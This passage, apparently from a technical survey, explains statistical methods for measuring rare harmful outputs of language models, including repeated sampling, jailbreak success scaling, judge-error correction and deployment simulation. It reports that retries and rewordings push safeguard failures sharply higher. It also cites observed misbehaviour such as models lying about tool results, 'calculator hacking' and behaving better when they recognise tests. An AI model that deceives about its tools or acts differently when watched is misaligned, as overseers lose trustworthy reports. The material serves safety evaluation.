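The first two methods treat the judge's scores as correct. If the judge is Detoxify, as in the system-prompt test, they guarantee a limit on Detoxify's scores, which may differ from how toxic people would rate the same text. Chen and colleagues aim to control the severity that human raters would assign, but their method needs only the machine judge once the model is deployed.

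The method takes a set of prompts, several responses to each, a machine score and a human rating for every response, and a limit on the CVaR. For each possible cut-off, it discards the responses whose machine score is at or above the cut-off and records the worst remaining human rating for each prompt. It calculates the CVaR of these ratings over all the prompts and adds a margin of 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence. It then looks for the highest cut-off at which this total is within the limit, and has been at every lower cut-off too.

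The system generates several responses to a prompt, drops those at or above the cut-off and shows the user one of the others. If none remain, it refuses. Because the method takes the worst human rating among the remaining responses, the system can show whichever is most helpful. The guarantee holds even with a poor judge, because the human ratings measure how many severe responses get past it. However, a poor judge leads to a lower cut-off, so the system has to refuse more often or generate more responses.

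The margin is much smaller than in quantile risk control. Using the standard errors in the table above, the bound on B's CVaR over the worst 1% is about 38, compared with 100 from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limits. Chen and colleagues also report tighter bounds than earlier work, but they achieve this by relying on the normal distribution, which describes the error in the estimate well only in large samples. They describe the guarantee as valid for finite samples in their introduction, but their main theorem covers only the limit as the number of prompts grows. The theorem also assumes that human ratings vary continuously, which is at best roughly true when a few people rate on a scale with few levels.

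The approximation is least reliable when the sample contains no severe response. For A's worst 0.1%, the standard error is zero, so the margin is zero and the "upper bound" is 40. If three in every 10,000 responses scored 100, the true value would be 58, but a test of this size would miss all of them about 5% of the time. For shares this small, a developer who needs protection against failures that haven't appeared yet should use the looser bounds of Snell and colleagues.

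Collecting more data from the same distribution helps only slowly. Eshra and colleagues cite Prompt Risk Control as an example of testing on a fixed prompt distribution, which keeps the measured rates meaningful but yields few observations of rare behaviour.

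## Failure rates for each prompt under repeated sampling

Testing a model with one response per prompt can't show how often it fails on each prompt. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists relying only on greedy decoding among the field's common flaws.

### One response or ten thousand

Angell and colleagues measured what a single response misses. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreaks, to five small open models with safety training. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature one. This is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response:

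| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each failed on five requests in the greedy test, so they looked equally safe. With repeated sampling, Llama at first failed on fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 responses per request it had failed on more.

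A request counts towards the 74.0% whether it fails once in 10,000 tries or every time, so the figure doesn't mean that Llama usually complies. The other 26% aren't necessarily safe, since some may fail too rarely to show up in 10,000 tries.

With this many responses, even a very accurate judge can produce false failures. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of the requests that a model always refuses will still show a "failure". The judge's error rate on Olmo's responses must have been lower than that, because only 17.9% of requests showed any failure. Even if all of those were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the error rate would be about one in 50,000. The rate could be higher for a model that writes differently, and Angell and colleagues list judge errors as a limitation.

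### Rewording the request

The wording of a request can matter as much as the number of tries. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. It refused to rewrite the other four, which concerned biosecurity. They then estimated each version's failure probability with importance sampling, which needs far fewer responses than direct sampling.

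Failure probabilities often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's failure probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

Estimates that small are hard to verify, so the researchers also sampled directly. For 100 of the requests, they generated 100 responses to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate, and counted the requests with at least one harmful response:

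| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

This compares one wording with the worst of 25, so a typical rewording may be no more dangerous than the original. But people who get a refusal often rephrase. Suppose someone makes the xenophobia request to Llama 100 times and picks one of the 25 rewordings at random each time. Even if only the worst rewording ever produces a harmful response, the chance of getting at least one is about 68%. With 100 tries at the original wording, the chance is about one in 77,000.

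A per-prompt failure probability applies only to the exact wording tested. To measure the risk of a request, an evaluator has to sample several wordings of it and several responses to each.

### The same average with different spreads

Repeated tries also separate models with the same average failure rate. The next table adds a third model, which fails 10% of the time on one prompt in ten, to the two imaginary models that each fail on 1% of responses. The share of prompts with at least one failure grows very differently:

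| Where the failures are | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every prompt | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% of the time on one prompt in ten | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Every time on one prompt in a hundred | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For users who ask once, the three models are equally risky. An attacker who can retry will get far more out of the first.

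A jailbreak method that works less often on a single try can still succeed on more requests when each request is tried many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini. Going by its fitted distributions, the first worked on about 27% of single tries and the second on about 15%. By 15 tries per request, the second had succeeded on more requests than the first. By 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first.

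The fullest summary is the distribution of per-prompt failure probabilities, which an evaluator can estimate by dividing each prompt's failures by its number of tries. But with few tries, these estimates are more spread out than the true probabilities. If every prompt fails 1% of the time and is tried ten times, about 90% of prompts will show no failures and the rest will show a failure rate of 10% or more. Someone who plotted those rates would wrongly conclude that a few bad prompts cause all the failures.

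### Failures within k tries

A simpler summary is the share of prompts with at least one failure in k tries. If the tries are independent, this is the average of

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

over all prompts, where p is the per-prompt failure probability. Researchers who test coding ability call the same quantity pass@k, because they count successes.

The obvious way to estimate the chance of at least one failure in repeated tries is to replace the true failure rate, p, with the observed rate, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this estimate is consistently too low. Suppose p is 1% and the evaluator has 100 responses to the prompt. The true chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is 63%, but the estimate averages only 47%. The main reason is that 37% of such samples contain no failures and so give an estimate of zero. Samples with more failures than expected don't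 make up for this, because the estimate can't go above 100%.

The paper's alternative has no such bias. If c of n responses failed, the estimate for one prompt is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain no failure. With one failure in ten responses and k = 5, exactly half the sets contain the failure, so the estimate is 50%. The obvious method gives 41%.

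The formula needs at least k responses to each prompt, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that n should be reasonably large relative to k for a stable estimate. The n responses must also be independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* criticises code evaluators who instead use the number of test cases that one program must pass as n. A safety evaluator would make a similar mistake by pooling the responses to different prompts. The pooled failure rate is 1% for all three imaginary models, so the formula would give about 63% at k = 100 for each.

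Sampling each prompt more times also doesn't make up for having few prompts. Beyer and colleagues report that common sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts. If half of 150 prompts fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on similar prompts runs from about 42% to 58%. They also criticise comparisons that mix single-try with many-try results, so any published rate should be accompanied by k, the number of tries per prompt.

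### The expected worst response

The share of prompts with a failure ignores how severe the failures are. The expected maximum accounts for severity by taking the worst score among k responses to each prompt and averaging it over all prompts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an early study of toxic text, reported both measures for 25 continuations per prompt and counted a toxicity score of 0.5 or more as a failure. Even on non-toxic prompts, all five models had a probability near or above 0.5 of producing at least one toxic continuation among the 25. If all prompts were equally risky, a failure rate of 2.7% per continuation would be enough to produce a probability of 0.5.

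Later papers still use these measures, but their results aren't always comparable. Both measures rise with k, as *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual model, points out. *Whispering Experts* (2024) kept the 25 continuations but scored them with its own classifier instead of the original service, Perspective API, because that service's model can change without notice. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) uses both names but describes the expected maximum as the highest toxicity a model could reach, and the toxicity probability as an average score. Neither description matches the 2020 definitions. The expected maximum is an average, so the worst response to some prompts will be more toxic than that average.

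The expected maximum is an average, so it can also miss a rare tail. Suppose the responses of models A and B don't depend on the prompt. With k = 25 responses, A's expected maximum is 19.5 and B's is only 20.5, because 25 of B's responses have just a 1.2% chance of including a score of 100. With k = 1,000, the expected maximums are 39.9 and 63.5. Whether the tail is visible therefore depends largely on the choice of k, as it does on the choice of share in CVaR.

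If an evaluator has n responses to a prompt, with n larger than k, the best estimate again uses every possible set of k. The i-th lowest score is the maximum in C(i − 1, k − 1) of the C(n, k) sets, so the estimate is

Σ (i-th lowest score) × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed from i = k to n.

### How failures grow with more tries

Measuring failures in 1,000 tries takes at least 1,000 responses per prompt, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer. The prediction depends on how many prompts have very low failure probabilities. After k tries, nearly all prompts with failure probabilities well above 1/k have failed at least once, and the prompts that haven't failed mostly have probabilities around or below 1/k.

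*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the chance of seeing no failure in k samples, averaged over prompts, falls as k grows. For any single prompt, this chance shrinks exponentially with k. But if the density of per-prompt failure probabilities p near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, the average shrinks only as k⁻ᵇ, a power law, because some prompts almost never fail.

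This pattern appeared in jailbreak data from several commercial models on 159 HarmBench requests. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose failures grew faster than a power law because every request succeeded against it within the number of tries allowed, leaving no very resistant prompts to slow the rise in the average.

Feng and colleagues turned this idea into a prediction method called SABER. It assumes that the per-prompt failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average is α/(α + β), and a smaller α puts more prompts close to zero. The method has three steps:

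1. Try each request n times and count the failures.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most likely. If B is the beta function, the probability of c failures in n tries is C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β).
3. Extrapolate from n tries to a larger number N.

Because step 2 allows for chance in the counts, it doesn't treat a request with no failures in 100 tries as perfectly safe. Under the Beta assumption, the share of requests with no failure in N tries is approximately

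[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N⁻ᵅ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, for example, has an average of 1%, like the three imaginary models. It predicts failures on 22% of prompts within 100 tries, 37% within 1,000 and 50% within 10,000.

For step 3, the researchers mostly use a version that starts from the share of requests that had already failed within n tries:

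share failing in N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share failing in n tries) × (n/N)ᵅ.

If 75% of requests have failed within 100 tries and α is 0.37, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 89%. A larger α means faster growth from the same starting point. (One passage in the paper describes the effect the other way round, which contradicts its own formula.)

### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, using all twelve combinations of three jailbreak methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. They collected 10,000 tries per request to establish the true rates, then used SABER with a random 100 of those tries to predict the share of requests that would fail within 1,000.

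SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the method that inserts each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the twelve errors in its results average 1.66.) The largest error was 6 points, for a combination in which SABER predicted that 82.5% of requests would fail and 88.6% did.

This is a good result, but SABER was compared with a weak baseline. The 2021 coding paper had already shown that the simpler method gives estimates that are too low, and that method always predicts zero for a request with no failures in the first 100 tries. SABER also tends to err in the dangerous direction, with nine of its twelve predictions too low and only two too high. The researchers acknowledge this tendency but haven't explained it.

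SABER can also estimate how many tries an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of requests. Using 200 tries per request, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are short extrapolations, as the largest true number is less than two and a half times the 200 tries measured.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) published a similar method a few months earlier in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They also fit a Beta distribution to the counts, and found that it predicted better than the usual straight-line fit on logarithmic axes. A straight-line fit assumes that the estimates for different k are independent and equally precise, but they come from the same responses and differ in precision. It can also follow an early trend that later slows.

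Kazdan and colleagues also suggest spending more tries on the prompts that fail least. For a simpler estimator, they show that the ideal number of tries for a prompt is proportional to

√(p × (1 − p)²ᵏ⁻¹),

which is highest when p = 1/(2k). To predict 1,000 tries, the most informative prompts are therefore those that fail about once in 2,000. A prompt that fails a quarter of the time will almost certainly fail within 1,000 tries, so measuring it more precisely adds little. The method worked well on synthetic data with a few very resistant prompts, but on real data the researchers had difficulty separating its benefit from that of the better fit.

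If more prompts are available, adding them is often better than adding tries. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 tries in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten tries on each of 1,000 prompts.

### When a Beta fit misleads

A Beta distribution implies that every prompt will eventually fail, so it overestimates the risk if some never do. Suppose half the prompts never fail and the other half fail 5% of the time. Just under 50% of all prompts will have failed after 100 tries, and the share will never exceed 50%. The Beta distribution with the same mean and variance has an α of 0.95, and SABER's formula then predicts that 94% will fail within 1,000 tries. SABER chooses α differently, so its own prediction would not be exactly 94%, but with any α above zero the prediction approaches 100% as the number of tries grows.

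Feng and colleagues propose adding a third parameter for the share of prompts that never fail. This share is hard to estimate because, after 100 tries, a prompt that never fails looks the same as one that fails once in 100,000. The problem matters more for more resistant models. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response to 82% of requests in 10,000 tries, and anyone fitting a curve to 100 tries would have to guess how many of those requests could ever fail.

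Of the twelve Beta fits in the SABER paper, nine passed its statistical checks, two failed and one was borderline. The paper attributes the last three results partly to too many requests that almost never or almost always failed. The predictions from those three fits were still reasonably accurate. But a fit can pass such a check and still be wrong about probabilities far below 1/n, because the counts contain almost no information about them.

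The tests were also fairly easy in that at least 72% of requests failed within 1,000 tries in every combination, so there were plenty of failures to fit. The tests don't show how well SABER would predict rare failures in a model that resists nearly everything, or extrapolate from 100 tries to a million.

The fitted curve also applies only to one set of requests, one way of asking and one judge, and changing any of these can alter α and β. For one jailbreak method against Llama-3.1-8B, 97.6% of requests failed within 1,000 tries according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. That gap is almost six times SABER's average error. The paper's confidence intervals allow only for random error in α, so they don't cover such differences.

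Both prediction methods assume every try is independent and has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes attackers who read each refusal and adapt their next attempt, and such attackers may need far fewer tries than the curve predicts.

SABER also needs a yes-or-no judgement of each response, so it discards severity. Feng and colleagues suggest extending it to several levels of severity. For now, an evaluator can fit a separate curve at each threshold, such as 40 and 100 for Model B, although higher thresholds leave fewer failures to fit.

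## What a test with few or no failures can show

If failure means a severity score of 90 or higher, Model A had no failures in 10,000 responses and Model B had five. Neither count gives the true failure rate, but each rules out some rates. For example, a model with a 1% failure rate would almost never produce 10,000 responses without a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each response, independently of the others. The chance of n responses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The evaluator looks for the p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

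(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in n responses can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For A, 10,000 responses with no failures give a limit of about 0.03%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

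The 95% means that if A's true failure rate were 0.03% or more, the test would have had at most about a 5% chance of finding no failures. The probability that A's rate is below 0.03% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible higher rates were before the test.

The rule can also be used to work out how large a test has to be. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, calculates that showing an error rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million. Beyer and colleagues found published safety evaluations with as few as 40 prompts, and 40 clean responses only show that the failure rate is below about 7%.

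Model B fails on 0.05% of responses, so 61% of 1,000-response tests would show no failures. The evaluator would then report an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is correct because B's true rate is below it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the evaluator needs about 6,000 responses.

The evaluator also has to fix the size of the test in advance and count every attempt. If a model fails on 0.1% of responses, a test of 2,995 responses has a 5% chance of showing no failures. If a developer can run up to five such tests and report only one with no failures, the chance of getting such a result rises to about 23%.

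### Intervals for a handful of failures

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of failures. For x failures in n responses and 95% confidence, its upper end is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which x or more would. Software computes both ends from the Beta distribution:

lower end = 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

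upper end = 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

(Beyer and colleagues say that the interval assumes all rates are equally likely beforehand, but it needs no such assumption.)

For B's five failures, the interval runs from 0.016% to 0.117%, so the upper end is about seven times the lower. For A, it runs from 0 to 0.037%. This upper end is slightly higher than the rule of three gives, because the rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side instead of splitting it between both.

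When a test produces no failures, the lower end of the interval for the failure rate is always zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a serious limitation, because it takes an enormous number of responses to establish that a model fails at all when failures are rare. One of the paper's tests produced no harmful responses, so the interval could not rule out a failure rate of zero.

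The intervals for A and B overlap, so the evaluator may want to test the difference directly. If both models had the same failure rate, each of the five failures would be equally likely to come from either. The chance that all five came from the same model would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. This two-sided p-value is just above the usual 5% cut-off. A sixth failure from B would have lowered it to about 3%.

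An evaluator who applied the cut-off strictly would report no significant difference between the models. That is a poor reason to treat them alike, because B did produce five severe responses.

### Smoothed rates

An observed rate of zero causes trouble in later calculations. It has no logarithm, and dividing B's rate by A's gives infinity. A common remedy is Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a failure and half a success:

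smoothed rate = (x + ½) / (n + 1).

This gives 0.005% for A and 0.055% for B, so B appears to fail eleven times as often. An older method, Laplace smoothing, adds a whole failure and a whole success, which gives 0.01% and 0.06%, a ratio of six. Because A had no failures, the ratio depends mostly on how much each method adds.

Jeffreys smoothing assumes a prior for the failure rate that gives extra weight to values near zero and one. With the same prior, the 95% upper limit on A's failure rate is about 0.019%, compared with 0.030% from the rule of three. The data are the same, so the prior is the reason the limit is lower. Smoothed rates are therefore fine for charts and ratios, but the rule of three is safer for a claim about how high A's failure rate could be.

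### Related prompts

All these calculations assume that responses are independent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* warns that this assumption can fail when test items have the same author or are derived from the same prompts. The problem is common in safety tests. Beyer and colleagues note that widely used collections such as AdvBench and XSTest consist mainly of prompts with a very repetitive structure.

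If a model refuses one request, it will probably refuse a close rewording, so the second refusal adds little information. When responses come in groups of m related ones, a standard approximation for the number of independent responses that would be equally informative is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two responses in the same group. Suppose A's 10,000 responses came from 400 requests, each in 25 wordings. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 2,900, and the upper limit on A's failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.10%. If all 25 wordings always give the same result, the effective size is 400 and the limit is 0.75%.

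An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every response had the same outcome. The cautious choice is to count the 400 requests rather than the 10,000 responses. The resulting limit holds for any correlation within the groups, provided the requests are independent draws from the population of interest.

Related prompts also weaken the evidence that B fails more often than A. If B's five failures all came from rewordings of one request, B would have one independent failure and A none, which is no evidence that their overall failure rates differ.

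### When most flags are false

At low failure rates, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the failures. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of responses, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 0.1% of harmless responses. A million responses will contain 100 failures and produce about 1,000 false alarms. About ten in eleven flags are false, and the flagged rate is about eleven times the true failure rate.

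The standard correction subtracts the expected false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that act as judges. For failures, it is

corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate),

where the catch rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags. In the example, this is (0.11% − 0.1%) / (100% − 0.1%), which gives back the true 0.01%.

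The evaluator has to estimate the false-alarm and catch rates from responses that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty of those estimates in the variance of the corrected rate:

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + r² × c(1 − c)/m₁ ] / (c − a)².

Here f is the flagged rate, r the corrected rate, a the false-alarm rate and c the catch rate. People have labelled m₀ harmless responses and m₁ harmful ones.

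In the example, if people have labelled 10,000 harmless responses, the standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, three times the failure rate. Almost all of that error comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Reducing the standard error to half the failure rate would take about 700,000 labelled harmless responses, nearly as many as the whole test contains.

The correction works much better when failures are common. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge accepts 30% of all responses. About 200 labelled responses are then enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but such an interval would be useless for a rate of 0.01%.

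When failures are rare, it takes less work to have people read every response the judge flags, about 1,100 out of a million in the example. This removes the false alarms without a formula, but it doesn't find failures the judge missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged responses hardly helps, because finding no failures in 3,000 of them would still be consistent with 0.1% of unflagged responses being failures, ten times the true failure rate. The evaluator can learn more by giving the judge a set of known failures and counting how many it catches.

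The judge's catch rate also affects what a test with no flagged responses can show. If a judge flags none of 10,000 responses, the flagged rate is below 0.03%, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03% divided by the catch rate. One candidate judge for the AILuminate jailbreak test missed 84.8% of violations, which would raise the limit to about 0.2%.

### Limits of the correction

Labelling is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse a comparison. Fiedler compared answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from a knowledge test. One judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate (Youden's J) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models identified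 the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence.

The correction divides by J, so a smaller J magnifies any error in the assumed rates. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether it differs between them. At very low failure rates, however, most flags can be false even when J is high. The judge in the example above has a J of 0.999, but ten of its eleven flags are false. If its false-alarm rate were just 0.05 percentage points higher for B than for A, that difference alone would produce about five extra flags for B in 10,000 responses.

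*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's error rates to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. The method calculates the flagged rate expected for a model exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for random error in both the test and the labelled set. A model passes if its flagged rate is below this threshold. The aim is to keep the chance of passing an unsafe model to 5%.

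Their main illustration uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged responses. With a limit of 0.1%, the test becomes almost impossible to pass. Suppose the judge has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a catch rate of 90%, and people have labelled 1,000 harmless responses. The formula then allows at most one flag in 10,000 responses, but even a model that never fails would get about ten. The formula also relies on a normal approximation that is poor for such small counts.

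### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues use a method they call deployment simulation to predict how often rare failures will occur in use. They replay the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations with a new model. An automated audit searches the new model's responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a judge model with fixed instructions counts the known kinds. After release, the researchers run the same judge on real conversations and compare the resulting rates with the predicted ones.

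The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The study excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not apply to those uses.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate and self-harm to lying about the results of a tool. For GPT-5.4, they froze their forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Across the three models, the 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight line. According to OpenAI's companion post, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

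The correlation makes the method look better than it is. Some categories are over a hundred times as common as others, so even a rough idea of which ones are common will give a high correlation. A harder test is to beat the assumption that a new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
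|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation came closer than GPT-5.2's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in eight of them. Changes of that size are the ones a developer most needs to know about before release.

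Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the categories both methods covered, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, and the existing tests got seven right.

The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast also predicted a fall, whereas the rate tripled. Random error can't explain this. GPT-5.2 supplied roughly 200,000 conversations, in which the forecast rate corresponds to about three cases, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for three cases runs from 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a mismatch with the live product's software, which they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the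 largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

Good forecasts don't show that the judge is right either, because the same judge produced both the predicted and the actual rates. If it wrongly flagged one response in 100,000, false alarms would account for most of the predicted rate for extremism.

A model may behave better when it recognises a safety test, so a clean result from a test it can recognise is weaker evidence about real use. Replayed conversations avoid this common problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

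Outside evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's traffic, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. For agents that write code, they used a language model to imitate the tools, since letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they were trying to predict. When the simulating model had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool results, another model could hardly tell simulated runs from real ones.

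### The smallest detectable rate

Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to find it in their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. To keep the chance of missing any of them to 5%, each can have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This requires about 20 expected cases of each kind, which in 700,000 conversations is a rate of 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000.

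The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower for the same number of conversations, but it applies only if the evaluator knows what to look for and recognises every case. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but the researchers acknowledge that the evidence it would detect one is limited. The only evidence is its discovery of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where that behaviour was fairly common. Even if the audit works perfectly, a behaviour just below the threshold could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion responses.

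The researchers give the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of a million would probably miss. That rate is far below the threshold. By the rule of three, showing that a failure is rarer than that would take about 30 million conversations without one. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling.

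## Sampling methods that aim at rare failures

Red-teamers write prompts meant to break a model's safeguards, so a red-team set can contain hundreds of severe responses from a model that almost never produces one in ordinary use. The set shows how bad failures can be, but as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, finding an input that triggers a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs. A representative sample shows how often failures occur, but it may contain none of the severe ones.

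In a histogram of red-team results, the height of each bar depends mostly on what the red-teamers chose to try. To turn the bars into frequencies, the evaluator has to give each response a weight:

weight = share of such cases in ordinary use / share of such cases in the test.

In the earlier example, all of Model B's scores of 100 came from one language, which made up 1% of prompts and had a 5% rate of such scores. An evaluator who draws half of a 1,000-response test from that language will get about 25 scores of 100. An unweighted histogram would show a rate of 2.5%, which is fifty times too high. Weighting each of the 25 scores by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 recovers the true rate of 25 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.05%. The standard error is about 20% of that rate, compared with about 140% for a representative sample of the same size.

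Each response in the other languages has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If just one of them scored 100, the estimated rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points, which is four times the true rate. Oversampling works well only if the evaluator guesses correctly where the failures are.

Calculating the weights also requires knowing how common each case is in ordinary use. Nobody knows how often users will type a prompt that a red-teamer has just invented, so the result from that prompt can't count towards a failure rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that any red-teaming method can be turned into a way of estimating frequencies if the evaluator can compute the weights.

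### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's responses. The evaluator takes them from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weights them to recover the original model's failure rate. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y to a fixed prompt, q(y) the altered version's probability, and h(y) equal to 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. The per-prompt failure probability is

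Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the altered version's responses. With N of them, the evaluator computes

estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(y) h(y), where w(y) = p(y) / q(y).

Over many repetitions, this estimate averages to the true probability, provided the altered version can produce every harmful response the original can. The evaluator computes p(y) and q(y) by running the response through both models and, for each model, multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the response's tokens.

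Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the altered version are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0005, meaning that the altered version was 2,000 times as likely to write it. The estimate is

100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001,

or one failure in 10,000 responses.

Yang and colleagues split the variance of such an estimate into two parts:

variance = (μ²/N) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ],

where μ is the true failure probability, r is the altered version's failure rate and D measures how unevenly the weights are spread among the harmful responses. In the example, r is 0.2 and D is zero because all the weights are equal. The standard error is then about 9% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need 1.25 million responses to match it. Real weights are far from equal, so real savings are much smaller than this factor of 2,500.

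### When a few weights dominate

A response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models accumulate. If the original model is 3% more likely than the altered version to choose each token of a 200-token response, the weight is 1.03²⁰⁰, or about 370. The weights of long responses can therefore differ by many orders of magnitude, and one or two responses may determine the whole estimate.

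The effective sample size, which also measured the loss of information from related prompts, has a version for weights:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw², summed over the harmful responses.

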